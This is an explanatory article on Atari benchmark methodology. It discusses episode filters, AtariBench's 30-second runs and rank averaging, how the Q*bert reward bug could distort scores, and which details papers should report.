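Filters can have a less obvious effect than patches. In Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan discard any test episode with signs of the treasure-room bug. An episode has to reach a treasure room to trigger the bug, so this may remove some of the agent's better games and lower the average. But if most of the discarded episodes got stuck early, the filter could raise the average, because those games would have scored low on legitimate points alone. Publishing the number of discarded episodes and the level each had reached would let readers judge which effect is larger.

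### Thirty-second games in AtariBench

A very short time limit protects against many of these problems. In AtariBench, Fu and colleagues give each vision-language model ten 30-second runs per game, and the emulator pauses while the model decides what to do. The model gets the current picture, its three most recent turns and the three most recent turns that brought a reward, and replies with one to ten actions. If the game ends early, the program immediately starts another, so every run has the same length. The researchers chose this rule because a brief instruction to stay alive could otherwise change the length of a run and the score.

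The 30-second runs may last only 15 seconds by the original console's clock. Fu and colleagues count 30 frames per second, which makes 900 frames per run, and repeat each action for three frames. The console draws 60 frames per second, so a run would take 15 seconds there if the researchers are counting the emulator's own frames. Giving time limits in frames would avoid the ambiguity.

A six-digit counter can't realistically roll over in so short a time, since the model would need to score more than 33,000 points a second. AtariBench also leaves out Asterix, Defender and Video Pinball, where researchers have confirmed rollovers, as well as BattleZone, Yar's Revenge and Montezuma's Revenge.

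Q\*bert is among the 20 games. To trigger the bug, a model would have to finish the first level and then pause at the right moment, which is unlikely within 30 seconds. Changing the colour of all 21 cubes in that level earns 525 points, while ten seconds on the blinking pyramid would earn about 5,800. If the bug occurred in one run out of ten, it would add about 580 points to the model's average and could roughly double it.

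The overall result would change much less, because Fu and colleagues rank the models in each game and then average the ranks. A bug that raised a model five places in Q\*bert would improve its average rank over 20 games by only 0.25, no matter how many points the bug awarded.

Fu and colleagues also check that each game's scores separate the models. Among other conditions, the best model's average must exceed that of random play by at least 0.8 standard deviations. If the only difference from random play were a bug that works in one run out of ten, the game would probably fail this test. The bug would increase the standard deviation as well as the average, so the gap would be only about 0.45 standard deviations. A bug that one model triggered in every run would pass easily, because the test doesn't check whether the game should have awarded the points.

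Delays affect short runs more than long ones. After a lost ball in Breakout, the game waits for the player to serve, and Fu and colleagues found that models could stall at this point. Ten seconds of waiting takes up a third of an AtariBench run but only 0.6% of a 30-minute episode. A rule that ends an episode after five minutes without a reward can't help in AtariBench, because its runs end long before then.

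### What a paper should report

Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons would disappear if papers gave a few more details, nearly all of which researchers already have in their logs:

- The score of every episode in every game, along with any averages over games. Readers can then calculate a mean, a median or an interquartile mean for themselves and look for unusual groups of scores.
- The random and human scores used for normalisation, or the name of the published table they come from.
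- The time limit in emulator frames, and the share of episodes that reached it. If most episodes reached the limit, a small difference between two agents means little.
- The version of ALE, the ROM's fingerprint, the available actions, the treatment of lost lives and the probability of sticky actions.
- The number of training frames and training runs, and how the researchers chose the version of the agent that they tested.
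- Every patch and filter, with the phase in which it was active and the result without it.
- Any reward bug that the researchers noticed, how many episodes it affected and how they counted the points.

An entry for Q\*bert might give an agent's average as 74,000 points over 30 episodes of up to 108,000 frames. It would add that two episodes ended on the blinking pyramid with 900,000 points each, and that the average is 14,800 if those two count only the points earned before the bug began. A reader could then exclude the bug by subtracting 446 percentage points from the agent's normalised Q\*bert score and 7.8 from its 57-game mean.
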